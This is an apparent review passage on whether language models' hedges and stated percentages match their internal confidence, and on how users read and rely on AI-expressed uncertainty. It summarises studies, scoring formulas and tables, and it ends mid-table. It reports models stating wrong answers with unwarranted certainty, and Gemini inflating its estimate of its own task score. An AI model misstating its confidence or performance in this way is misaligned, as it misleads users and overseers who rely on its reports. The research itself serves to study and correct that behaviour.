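Raters can easily penalize caution by accident. The two raters in the 2026 study at first marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and they agreed closely in doing so. Sadi and colleagues noticed the problem before the final analysis and reclassified 247 replies as abstentions. Under the original labels, a model that asked which chief the user meant would often have scored no better than one that named the wrong tribe.

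## Does a model's wording match its own internal confidence?

A model's wording matches its internal confidence only loosely. Without special instructions, models state almost every answer without hedging, including answers they would contradict on another attempt. Prompts can make them hedge more, but they add many of the extra hedges to answers they would repeat every time. Asking for a percentage doesn't solve the problem, because models often give high numbers for answers they get wrong.

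### Scoring the match

For a single claim, Yona and colleagues score faithful calibration as

1 − |D − C|,

where D is the claim's decisiveness and C is the model's internal confidence in it. A flat "The Corinth Canal opened in 1893" has a decisiveness of about 0.95. If the model's internal confidence is 0.55, the score is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. A hedge that readers took to mean 60% would raise the score to 0.95. An answer that makes several claims gets the average of their scores.

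A plain average over all answers would give too high a score to a model that never hedges. If D is always 1, each score equals C, so the average is the model's average internal confidence, which can reach about 0.8 even on hard questions. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten bins by internal confidence, average the scores within each bin, and then average the ten results. Low-confidence bins then count as much as high-confidence bins, even if they contain fewer answers. The table shows the scores that four ways of wording answers would get, with five confidence levels instead of ten bins.

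| Wording | C = 0.1 | C = 0.3 | C = 0.5 | C = 0.7 | C = 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always certain (D = 1) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Exactly backwards (D = 1 − C) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| Always an even chance (D = 0.5) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| Perfect match (D = C) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5, so Yona and colleagues use that figure as their baseline. They also give 0.5 as the score for a random level of decisiveness. That is correct if the wording switches at random between complete certainty and complete doubt, but a level picked evenly from the whole range would average 0.67. A model that worded every answer as if it were 50% confident would score about 0.75, although readers couldn't tell from the wording which answers were less certain. A score between 0.5 and 0.75 can therefore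 come from a model hedging the answers it is less confident in, or just from hedging more overall. To tell these apart, researchers also need to check whether decisiveness rises and falls with internal confidence.

Yona and colleagues tested five Gemini and GPT models on two sets of factual questions, one with many obscure subjects and one of real search queries. With an ordinary prompt, the models scored 0.52 to 0.57 because none of them hedged. Telling them to hedge when unsure raised Gemini Ultra to 0.70 on the obscure questions, but every other score stayed below 0.60. Adding examples of good hedging raised GPT-4 from 0.58 to 0.63 on those questions but lowered Gemini Ultra from 0.70 to 0.53. Even in two of the best cases, decisiveness was only weakly correlated with internal confidence.

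These scores depend on a second model that judges how decisive each answer sounds. Yona and colleagues found that their judge's ratings generally agreed with those of surveyed readers. But when Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested the same method on 300 hedged answers in *MetaFaith*, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.21 with people's, compared with 0.67 for their own version. Small differences between the 2024 scores therefore mean little. The main finding is more reliable, because even a crude judge can detect that a model never hedges.

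### Prompts that ask for doubt

Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on 10 datasets. With no instruction about uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Choosing the best simple instruction for each dataset raised them to between 0.50 and 0.62, and the exact wording made little difference.

The researchers then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write longer prompts that tell a model it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and give it examples of hedges. They call this approach MetaFaith, after metacognition, psychologists' term for awareness of one's own thinking. It raised average scores by up to 0.30 compared with giving no instruction. When human annotators compared MetaFaith answers with answers produced using a simple instruction, they chose the MetaFaith answers 83% of the time.

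To see which part of the prompt mattered, the researchers removed the text about sensing uncertainty and kept the examples. These are the scores on the obscure questions.

| Model | Simple instruction | Examples of hedges only | Full MetaFaith prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
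| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The examples alone produced at least half of the improvement in every model. Liu and colleagues conclude that the text about sensing uncertainty is crucial because removing it lowered every score. However, no score exceeds 0.75, which a model could get by hedging everything equally. The longer prompt may have helped models notice their own uncertainty or made them hedge more often. With the simpler prompts, only 2 of the 16 models showed a statistically significant correlation between their average decisiveness on a dataset and their average internal confidence on it.

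Some published scores are too low for wording alone to explain. If all ten bins contain answers, even the worst possible wording scores at least 0.2, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.00 on one dataset. Gani and colleagues later pointed out that some bins can be empty or nearly empty, which makes the score unstable. The same problem may affect another MetaFaith finding. Liu and colleagues report that two methods for making confidence match accuracy lowered faithfulness scores from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29, and many of the resulting scores are below 0.2. The methods may have made the models' wording less faithful, but probably not by as much as the scores fell.

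### Letting each model define its own words

A model that uses hedges consistently could still score badly if it uses them differently from people. If it wrote "perhaps" only when its internal confidence was about 80%, readers could learn to interpret the word that way.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this idea on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 11 datasets. They gave each marker a value, called marker internal confidence, equal to the model's average internal confidence in the sentences where it used that marker. For example, if a model wrote "I think" in three sentences with internal confidence of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, its "I think" would have a value of 0.6. This differs from the values that VOCAL fits, which depend on how often answers with a marker are correct. Liu and Cohan also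 treated the absence of a hedge as a marker with its own value.

The researchers checked how well these values predicted a model's internal confidence in new sentences. The average error was 8 to 16 percentage points on new questions from the same dataset, depending on the model, and 12 to 29 points when the values came from a different dataset. The last two columns below show how closely the ranking of the markers matched from one dataset to another, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

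| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other dataset | Ranking, all sentences | Ranking, hedged sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 points | 22 points | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 points | 29 points | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 12 points | 21 points | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 10 points | 20 points | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 11 points | 13 points | 0.88 | 0.27 |

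In four of these five models, the ranking became much less consistent when the researchers left out the unhedged sentences. The models roughly separated answers that needed a hedge from those that didn't, but most didn't consistently rank "probably" above "possibly" across subjects. Readers of such a model could learn something from whether it hedged, but much less from which hedge it used.

The markers' values were also close together. For GPT-5, their standard deviation within a dataset averaged at most 16 points, while applying them to another dataset gave an error of 26 points. A table translating GPT-5's hedges into confidence levels would therefore be off by more than the hedges typically differ from each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors of any model, at 8 and 12 points, but its markers hardly differed from each other. If a model has similar internal confidence in nearly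 every sentence, its confidence is easy to predict whatever words it uses.

The values shifted partly because datasets differ in difficulty. A marker tended to have a higher value on datasets where the model was more accurate, so a model's "likely" could have a higher value on an easy quiz than on a hard exam. A reader who doesn't know how hard a question is for the model can't adjust for this.

Liu and Cohan also tried a MetaFaith-style prompt on four models, and the markers' values moved closer together in all four. This supports the less favorable explanation of MetaFaith's gains, because the values should have spread out if the prompt had taught models to match each marker to a level of confidence.

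### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer, which gives them more chances to express doubt. Gani and colleagues scored the wording of these steps in seven models, including two ordinary chat models for comparison. They used five datasets, ranging from competition mathematics to legal reasoning. They estimated internal confidence from hidden states, token probabilities and resampling, as with the QwQ-32B figures.

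The wording appeared more or less faithful depending on which estimate of confidence Gani and colleagues used. Across whole reasoning texts, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with confidence from token probabilities but only at 0.10 with confidence from resampling. They suggest that token probabilities follow the surface wording more closely. Many different words could come after "Wait, maybe", so a hesitant phrase may lower the token probabilities as well as the decisiveness. Some of the 0.63 correlation could therefore reflect word choice rather than the model's certainty about what it is saying.

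The two models that Gani and colleagues tested most fully scored 0.66 to 0.78 on average. These scores aren't comparable with those in the MetaFaith study, most of which were lower, because Gani and colleagues changed the scoring to cover only the range of confidence that a model shows. If that range ran from 0.70 to 0.95, a model could score about 0.83 by always sounding certain.

Training a model to reason can make it sound less sure without an equal drop in its internal confidence. The researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that other developers had trained on reasoning texts from a larger model. On graduate-level questions, its decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its confidence, estimated from hidden states, rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.89. Its faithfulness score fell from 0.82 to 0.53. A Qwen model changed in the same way when confidence was estimated from hidden states.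 When it was estimated from token probabilities, Llama's confidence again rose slightly, but Qwen's fell from 0.91 to 0.82, much less than its decisiveness, which fell from 0.96 to 0.58. Both models' faithfulness scores fell under both estimates. But "Wait, is that right?" in the middle of a calculation may be a cue to check the last step rather than a report of doubt. The study scored the reasoning as well as the final answer, so a user who reads only the answer may never see this hesitation.

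Prompts that had raised the scores of ordinary models barely changed them here. A simple instruction, alone or combined with a MetaFaith prompt, changed average faithfulness by about zero under all three estimates. The combined prompt did make the models more accurate, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

### Percentages on request

A model can state its confidence as a percentage, which avoids the problem of interpreting words. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that percentages stated by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude were typically better calibrated than the models' token probabilities. On three sets of questions, asking for a number often cut the expected calibration error in half. Earlier work had suggested that training on human preferences made token probabilities less reliable, which would make them a weak baseline.

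The models' stated percentages were better calibrated than their token probabilities, so they cannot have been faithful reports of those probabilities. Faithful reports would have been less well calibrated and therefore less useful.

Later findings were more mixed. Liu and colleagues cite studies that disagree on whether stated confidence is better than token probabilities, and one that found that stated values cluster in a narrow range. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues as evidence that larger models are less overconfident, and a 2025 study as evidence that step-by-step reasoning also reduces overconfidence.

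Models can also misjudge how well they have done on a whole task. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked people and four chatbots to estimate their scores before and after tasks such as trivia quizzes and guessing what a sketch showed. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's account of the study, reports that both groups were overconfident beforehand, but only the people adjusted their estimates afterwards. Gemini predicted it would recognise about 10 of 20 sketches, recognised fewer than one on average, and then estimated it had got more than 14 right.

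The researchers collected data over two years and found overconfidence in successive versions of the chatbots, though Gemini's sketch results were an extreme case. ChatGPT-4 recognised 12.5 of the 20 sketches, about as many as people did. The researchers compared stated confidence with accuracy, so their results don't explain why Gemini's estimate was so high. Gemini might have had high internal confidence in each wrong guess, in which case its estimate matched that confidence, or the estimate might have had little to do with it.

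### Do words, numbers and "I don't know" share one signal?

If hedges, percentages and refusals all came from the same internal signal, improving one might improve the others. Researchers have looked for such a signal by changing the internal calculations of small open models and watching how the output changes.

*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that a single pattern in a model's hidden states controls how much doubt it expresses. To find this pattern, the researchers averaged the hidden states for questions the model answered with the most doubt and subtracted the average for questions it answered with the least. Adding the pattern to the hidden states made three models from different companies sound less sure, and subtracting it made them sound more sure. A pattern from one set of questions also worked on two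 other sets.

The pattern controls how much doubt the model expresses, but it only partly tracks the model's internal confidence. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between expressed doubt and semantic entropy was 0.59 on a trivia dataset, 0.38 on search queries and 0.05 on obscure questions. The last figure may exaggerate the mismatch, because Llama declined to answer 43% of the obscure questions. Semantic entropy is low when a model's repeated answers agree, so a model that replies "I don't know" every time is treated as certain.

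Ji and colleagues then steered Llama to express more uncertainty when semantic entropy was high. Averaged over the three datasets, confident wrong answers fell from 32.4% of all replies to 22.3%. Roughly two-thirds of this drop came from Llama giving fewer wrong answers, and the rest from hedging them. Refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%, and correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%.

Mazzaccara and colleagues compared words, refusals and numbers as ways of expressing uncertainty in one small model, Qwen3-4B. They gave it short logic puzzles. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and it isn't in the white one. Asked whether the pencil is in the blue box, the model should, depending on the format, say that it "might" be, reply "I don't know" or give a confidence score below 5 on a 1-to-5 scale. When the puzzle left the answer open, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases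 with words, 27% with "I don't know" as an option and 80% with numbers.

The researchers identified 20 internal features that pushed Qwen3-4B towards words such as "might". When they suppressed these features on puzzles where the model had correctly expressed doubt, it stopped expressing doubt entirely. Suppressing 20 features linked to certainty had no such effect on correct answers that expressed certainty. The model therefore seems to assert things by default and to express doubt only when a small group of features overrides this.

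Strengthening the same 20 features corrected some of the model's errors, but the effect depended heavily on the format.

| Format | Wrongly certain answers | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 34 | 32 |
| "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 241 | 1 |

Worded confidence and refusals therefore share at least part of their mechanism in this model. Numerical scores may depend on something else, or the same features may be too weak to change them, since the model already gave the score 5 an average probability of 0.95 in these cases. The numerical prompt was also less clear because it asked for a confidence score without first having the model answer the puzzle, so a 5 could mean "I am certain that nobody can tell."

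In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied only numerical confidence ratings. They had two models with about 3 billion parameters answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they swapped in the correct one and measured how the model's preference for high ratings over low ones changed. They looked for the cause in cases where the swap lowered confidence sharply. A small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, was responsible for most of the preference for high ratings. Removing less than 0.6% of the connections between components reduced that preference by 74 to 79%.

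Zhao and colleagues call these ratings inflated, which is true relative to accuracy. But in the cases they used to find the mechanism, the model rated its own wrong answer above the correct one, and those ratings may have matched its internal confidence. Someone who firmly believes the canal opened in 1882 would also rate that date above 1893. The researchers note that their measure tracks stated confidence, not the model's underlying uncertainty.

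Switching off the influence of the ten most important components cut the calibration error of Llama 3.2 3B on obscure questions from 0.570 to 0.018, with a Brier score of 0.161. The intervention may have done this by making the model give nearly every answer the same low rating. A model that was right 20% of the time and rated every answer at 20% would get similar results, with a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.16. A softer intervention left a larger calibration error, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146, so it probably kept more of the difference between the ratings for right and wrong answers.

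### Is there one internal confidence to match?

All of these comparisons assume that a model has an internal confidence for its wording to match. Gani and colleagues suggest that it may not have a single one, because their three estimates conflicted on the same text. If so, "unfaithful" might only mean that the wording disagreed with whichever estimate the researcher chose. Liu and colleagues chose resampling for their main experiments after finding that other estimates matched the wording poorly, but in the reasoning models, resampling matched the wording worse than token probabilities did.

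Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, define faithful wording by how consistently a model answers. "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer again, and "I am uncertain" means that it would probably give a conflicting one. Anyone can test this by asking again, without knowing what happens inside the model. A model that would name 1893 in 11 of 20 replies and other years in the rest should hedge, whether or not its hidden states contain anything that deserves to be called "confidence".

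Confidence under this definition depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a chatbot's choice of words. At a temperature near zero, a model gives almost the same reply every time, so it would seem highly confident even if another date had been nearly as likely. Ji and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 for their repeated samples, which allows less likely answers to appear. A claim that a model would repeat its answer is therefore incomplete without the temperature used.

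If internal confidence means only this kind of consistency, some findings hold up much better than others. A model that never hedges but contradicts itself from one reply to the next is misleading under any theory of what happens inside it. Liu and Cohan's results also hold up, because they measured confidence by resampling and found that the same hedge went with different levels of consistency in different subjects. But a 0.05 difference between two prompts, or a ranking of models by faithfulness, could change with a different confidence estimate or temperature. The drop in faithfulness after reasoning training is somewhere in between, because it appeared under two estimates but Gani and colleagues didn't report a resampling estimate for that comparison.

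Users mostly want to know whether an answer is right, not whether the model would repeat it. Yona, Geva and Matias report that internal confidence signals usually have an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In their simulation of a model with an AUROC of 0.71 and a 25% error rate, cutting errors to 5% by refusing doubtful questions would mean withholding 52% of the correct answers. They therefore want models to hedge doubtful answers instead of withholding them. But the hedges could separate right answers from wrong ones only as well as the signal they are based on. Even if the wording matched a signal with an AUROC of 0.71 perfectly, a wrong answer would sound at least as sure as a right one in about three of every ten such pairs.

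## How sure do users think an AI's answer is?

Readers tend to overestimate how likely an AI's answer is to be right, and they can barely tell right answers from wrong ones by reading the explanations. A hedge lowers their estimate, while a longer explanation raises it even if the answer is wrong. Two people can also interpret the same words differently because they have different expectations about AI, the subject and how people hedge in their own language.

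### What models know and what readers think

Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. Each person judged 40 answers from one model. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions. Participants saw the model's explanation but not its internal confidence, which the researchers had estimated from token probabilities.

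In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models wrote by default. In the second, 179 people read explanations in nine versions. Each version began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. The researchers kept only the ratings where the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence, to simulate an assistant that says "I am not sure" only when its internal confidence is low.

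| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected calibration error** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Readers, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **AUROC** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Readers, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

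Steyvers and colleagues define the calibration gap as the difference between the model's calibration error and the readers' calibration error. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, the gap shrank from 0.16 to 0.05 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.14 to 0.07 for PaLM 2. For GPT-4o mini, the gap was only 0.02 to begin with, and matched wording left readers better calibrated than the model, whose internal confidence was too low on trivia.

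The discrimination gap is the same comparison for AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. With default explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling the two apart. Matched wording closed between a third and two-thirds of this gap.

Everyone in the experiment saw some phrases that matched the assistant's internal confidence and some that didn't. If the wording always matched, readers might learn to trust it more, as players did in the Marvin game. But the researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on the same data, which inflates the results. Averaged over every cut-off they tried, the AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65 and the calibration error was 0.20, still better than with default explanations.

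Prompting a model to sound unsure can also change the content of its explanation. One question was about what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5's short, unsure explanation of the right answer, velocity, ended by naming a different option as correct. That contradiction gave readers a better reason for doubt than the words "I am not sure". The researchers also checked their results by varying the wording another way. They had the models rewrite their default explanations with more or less confidence, and tested these on another 81 people. The results were similar, with an AUROC of 0.68 for GPT-3.5 and 0.69 for PaLM 2.

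Readers were more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare statements, and more confident still in answers with long explanations. The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, the short ones 24 to 34, and the bare statements 9. But the extra words didn't help readers find the mistakes. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the analysis found more support for no difference than for a difference.

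### Would readers overestimate today's models?

The calibration results depend on which questions the researchers chose. They picked questions so that the models' internal confidence was spread fairly evenly, which made hard questions more common than in the original collections. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a broad sample of 5,000 trivia questions right but only 63% of those in the experiment. If readers put the chance that its answers were right at 80% on average (an invented figure), they would overestimate its accuracy by 17 points in the experiment and underestimate it by 5 points on the broad sample.

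Readers may therefore overestimate today's more accurate models by less, or even underestimate them on easy questions. But greater accuracy alone wouldn't help readers find the remaining mistakes. These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show how well readers can tell right answers from wrong ones using the default explanations of 2026 models. A newer model's explanations would help only if they differed between right and wrong answers in ways that readers notice.

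### What readers take as evidence of knowledge

People judge how much someone knows partly by how specific that person's language is. Bower, Han and colleagues (2024), in *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*, had 100 people take quizzes on subjects such as basketball and classic rock and describe related pictures. Another 160 people took quizzes too, then compared two writers' descriptions of the same pictures and chose the writer they thought knew more. They chose correctly 65% of the time after reading one description from each writer and 74% after reading twelve. The researchers estimated that even someone who had seen half of each writer's quiz results could choose correctly only 79% of the time.

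A specific detail is one that a reader couldn't get just by looking at the picture. One writer described a photograph of Stephen King by giving his name, which was right, and calling him the writer of *Jurassic Park*, which was wrong. The paper's regression results imply that one more detail multiplied the odds by these amounts:

| | One more true detail | One more false detail |
|---|---|---|
| Odds that the writer really knew more | × 1.25 | × 0.96 |
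| Odds that a judge with a 50% quiz score chose the writer | × 1.38 | × 1.15 |
| Odds that a judge with a 90% quiz score chose the writer | × 1.38 | × 1.00 |

False details impressed the less knowledgeable judges, although such details gave almost no evidence of knowledge. Bower and colleagues write that knowledgeable judges penalized false details, but according to these figures, a judge who scored 90% ignored them.

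Detail was a useful cue in this experiment because people who knew little mostly left it out, and only about 14% of the specific statements were false. A language model can easily add details to a wrong answer, so relying on detail may work well with people and badly with AI. Length was less useful even with people, since there was no good evidence that knowledgeable writers used more words. Bower and colleagues warn that fluent writing can also mislead readers, but they didn't test fluency separately.

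Sources also make an answer more convincing. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people rated a chatbot's answers as more trustworthy when they came with citations. The researchers had attached random citations to some of these answers, so the presence of a citation was little evidence that an answer was supported. Because people rated their trust rather than estimating the probability that an answer was correct, the result doesn't show how many percentage points a citation adds to that estimate.

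Some assistants also show the reasoning behind an answer. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found that showing the reasoning raised the share of final decisions that agreed with the AI from 88.7% to 90.7%. When people had relevant information that they knew the AI lacked, it still raised agreement from 77.3% to 81.7%. Brief and extensive reasoning had about the same effect, which seems to conflict with the length effect that Steyvers and colleagues found. But agreement is a coarser measure, because a reader can become more confident in an answer they already accept without changing their decision.

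The reasoning a model displays may contain signs of doubt, but readers don't always read them that way. *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of ways to display reasoning, reports that some participants became more doubtful after seeing a model repeatedly check itself and hesitate. Most of the others said understanding the reasoning better made them trust it more. The questions were easy to verify, and participants judged about 90% of the answers correctly, so the study can't show whether seeing hesitation helps people find mistakes on hard questions.

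What people already believe about an AI affects how confident they think it is, even when it gives no explanation. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments in which people watched humans and AI systems make choices and rated how confident each one seemed. An early version, *Illusions of Confidence in Artificial Systems*, reports that the ratings depended partly on how long a choice took. People also rated the AI as more confident than the human when both behaved identically.

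Colombatto and Fleming found this difference in visual tasks and general knowledge, but it was smaller for recognizing emotions, a more subjective task. They also changed what people believed about the abilities of the human and the AI, and found that those beliefs explained the difference. This suggests that people can think an AI sounds sure because they expect it to be good at the task, not because of anything in its answer.

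### The same phrase in different conversations

How people interpret a confidence phrase also depends on its context. *Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) used a trivia game like the one with Marvin, but showed players only the opening words of each answer. Players chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up, which shows roughly whether they thought it was more likely right than wrong. Each of the three experiments had 50 participants.

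In the first, an AI began half its answers with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" Greetings raised its warmth ratings by 33% on average and its competence ratings by 8%, but reliance by only 1.7%. The paper also reports a 30% difference in reliance linked to how competent people thought the AI was. That figure compares participants with different opinions of the AI, so it doesn't mean a greeting can raise reliance by 30%. Some participants may also have justified relying on the AI by rating it as more competent.

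The second experiment tested the effect of earlier answers. Two AIs used the same moderate phrases, but one also used boosters such as "I'm certain", and the other also used hedges such as "it could be". People relied on the moderate phrases about 5 percentage points more often when they came from the AI that hedged. The difference reached 20% for "I'm pretty sure it's...". A moderate phrase seems to sound stronger alongside hedges than alongside boosters. Participants still rated the hedging AI as less competent, at 2.45 out of 5 compared with 3.35 for the other AI.

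The third experiment changed the subject of the questions. This is how often people relied on each kind of phrase:

| Phrase | College maths | Abstract algebra | Philosophy | World religions | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | 90% | 87% | 89% | 84% | 83% |
| Moderate | 59% | 60% | 53% | 51% | 50% |
| Hedge | 15% | 12% | 6% | 7% | 7% |

Zhou and colleagues suggest that people think of AI as a machine that is good at calculation. Alternatively, people may rely on the AI for algebra even when they have doubts, because they find the answer to an algebra problem harder to look up than the meaning of a religious term. Asking people how likely the AI's answer is to be correct, instead of whether they would rely on it, would distinguish these explanations.

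The smaller effects in these experiments are also less certain than they look from the paper's statistics. The test comparing the two AIs in the second experiment appears to count 1,000 computer-generated resamples of the data as separate observations, which makes the evidence from 50 people look much stronger than it is.

### Hedges in other languages

Zhou and colleagues recruited only people in the United States for the Marvin game, but hedging customs differ between languages. Japanese speakers often say "I think" and "maybe" by default, so a Japanese hedge may reflect politeness or habit rather than doubt. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested whether this affects how people interpret AI. They recruited 45 bilingual people each for French, German and Japanese, who played the trivia game in both that language and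 English.

People relied more on every kind of epistemic marker, including hedges, when playing in Japanese than the same people did in English. French and German speakers interpreted hedges and moderate phrases about the same way in those languages as in English. Comparing the same people in two languages matters because groups of speakers may differ in other ways. For example, reliance on boosters was 55% in French and 66% in English across all three groups, yet the researchers found that the French speakers treated the two languages' markers much alike.

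GPT-4o seems to follow the same customs. When the researchers prompted it to use epistemic markers, 59% of the markers it produced in Japanese were hedges, compared with about 4% in English. More hedging doesn't necessarily make Japanese readers more doubtful, because readers learn little from a hedge if nearly every sentence has one.

Rathi and colleagues also estimated how often an answer with a booster would be both wrong and relied on, by multiplying the reliance rate for boosters by the share of answers with boosters that were wrong. For GPT-4o this gave 0.66 × 0.11, or about 7%, in English and 0.79 × 0.15, or about 12%, in Japanese. The calculation leaves out how often the model uses boosters, so it doesn't show that Japanese users face a greater risk overall. It also assumes that readers can't tell which of the boosted answers are wrong.

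### Do people read an AI's hedge as they would a person's?

Steyvers and colleagues found that, for all three models, people's estimates of how likely an answer was to be correct were lowest with "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure", and highest with "I am sure". Readers also seem to apply their own language's customs to AI, as the Japanese results show, and to adjust to how strongly a particular AI usually words its answers. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Schuster and Degen in which people adjusted similarly to how human speakers used such phrases.

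Research on people also suggests that hedges can change how much readers trust a source, as well as make a claim seem less likely. *From Delays to Densities* (2024) reviews findings that hedges make an argument seem less sound and its author less credible, but make descriptions of medical research seem more trustworthy. Readers may expect caution from a scientist and see its absence as a bad sign. If they expect a computer to know the answer, the same hedge could make it look incompetent.

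Colombatto and Fleming's results give some reason to think that people treat AI differently from how they treat other people, because a reader who starts out thinking an AI is sure might discount its hedges. Warmth also seems to have a different effect. Zhou and colleagues note that people often see a warmer person as less competent, but participants in their experiment saw the friendlier AI as slightly more competent.

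A hedge can also make an AI seem less confident without having much effect on whether the reader believes its answer. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the researchers added hedges to exactly those turns of a shared task in which the AI was wrong. Participants rated the AI as 50 points less confident on these turns, but their estimates of whether it was correct fell by only 17 points. They seem to have had other reasons to think the AI might be right, and they had no way of knowing that every hedge marked a mistake.

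None of these experiments directly compares how readers interpret hedges from a person and from an AI. A direct test would show everyone the same hedged answer, tell half that a person wrote it and half that an AI did, and ask how likely the answer is to be right. Colombatto and Fleming made this kind of comparison for choices but not for hedged sentences. Until someone does, it is reasonable to assume that readers will rank an AI's phrases in much the same order as a person's, but not that they will assign them the same probabilities.

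### When confidence does not persuade

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) found that the most confident AI answers did not always change the most minds. In the study, 304 people in the United States judged factual claims and opinions on a scale from 0 to 100%, read an AI response and then judged each claim again. The responses had either little or a lot of detail, such as facts, statistics and sources, and expressed low, medium or high confidence.

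Detailed responses with medium confidence changed people's beliefs the most. Highly confident responses also moved people towards the AI's position, but were less likely to make them switch sides. This may be because people distrust an answer that flatly contradicts them, but are more willing to reconsider when the answer is more moderate. How much people changed their beliefs also depended on how strongly they held them at first and whether the claim was a fact or an opinion.

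Surprisingly many responses moved people away from the AI's position. This was more common when the AI expressed low confidence, and often happened because people had misunderstood which side the AI was on. Wu and colleagues suggest that low confidence may also have made people distrust the AI. A hedge can therefore obscure the answer as well as make the reader too doubtful.

Readers' existing beliefs can affect their trust more than the quality of the explanation does. In *Critical or Compliant?*, people read chains of reasoning with deliberate errors, and their trust depended most on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion. People who agreed were also less likely to notice the errors. Missing an error could also make people more likely to agree, since they would have less reason to reject the conclusion.

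Readers who know a subject are somewhat harder to mislead, but confidence in their own knowledge may not help them. In the picture experiment, judges who did well on the quizzes were less impressed by false details. Steyvers and colleagues instead divided their participants by how well they expected to do on similar questions. The more confident group was hardly better at telling GPT-3.5's right answers from its wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.58) and was no better calibrated.

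## Does stated uncertainty change what users decide?

People generally accept an AI's answer less often when it contains a hedge, but they don't necessarily make better decisions. Hedges help when they appear mostly in wrong answers, or when they prompt people to check and find the mistake. Otherwise, people reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

### How to measure reliance

Perceived confidence is a belief about an answer, while reliance is acting on that answer. The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, or how often a person's final answer matches the AI's. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, note that agreement doesn't prove reliance, because people might have reached the same answer on their own. But if two groups see the same answers with different wording and one group agrees less, the wording is probably the reason.

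Other experiments ask people to answer on their own first, then show them the AI's advice and let them change their minds. For multiple-choice questions, researchers count how often people switch to the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, they calculate the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Weight of advice measures how far people move from their first estimate toward the advice they receive, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). Someone who guesses that a jar holds 300 beans, hears 500 from the AI and settles on 400 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

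Researchers also need to count right and wrong answers separately. The table below shows invented results for 100 yes-or-no questions, of which the AI gets 50 right. Users who reject the AI's answer give the opposite one.

| | Plain answers | Less trust in every answer | Less trust in wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 45 | 35 | 45 |
| Right answers rejected | 5 | 15 | 5 |
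| Wrong answers accepted | 35 | 25 | 25 |
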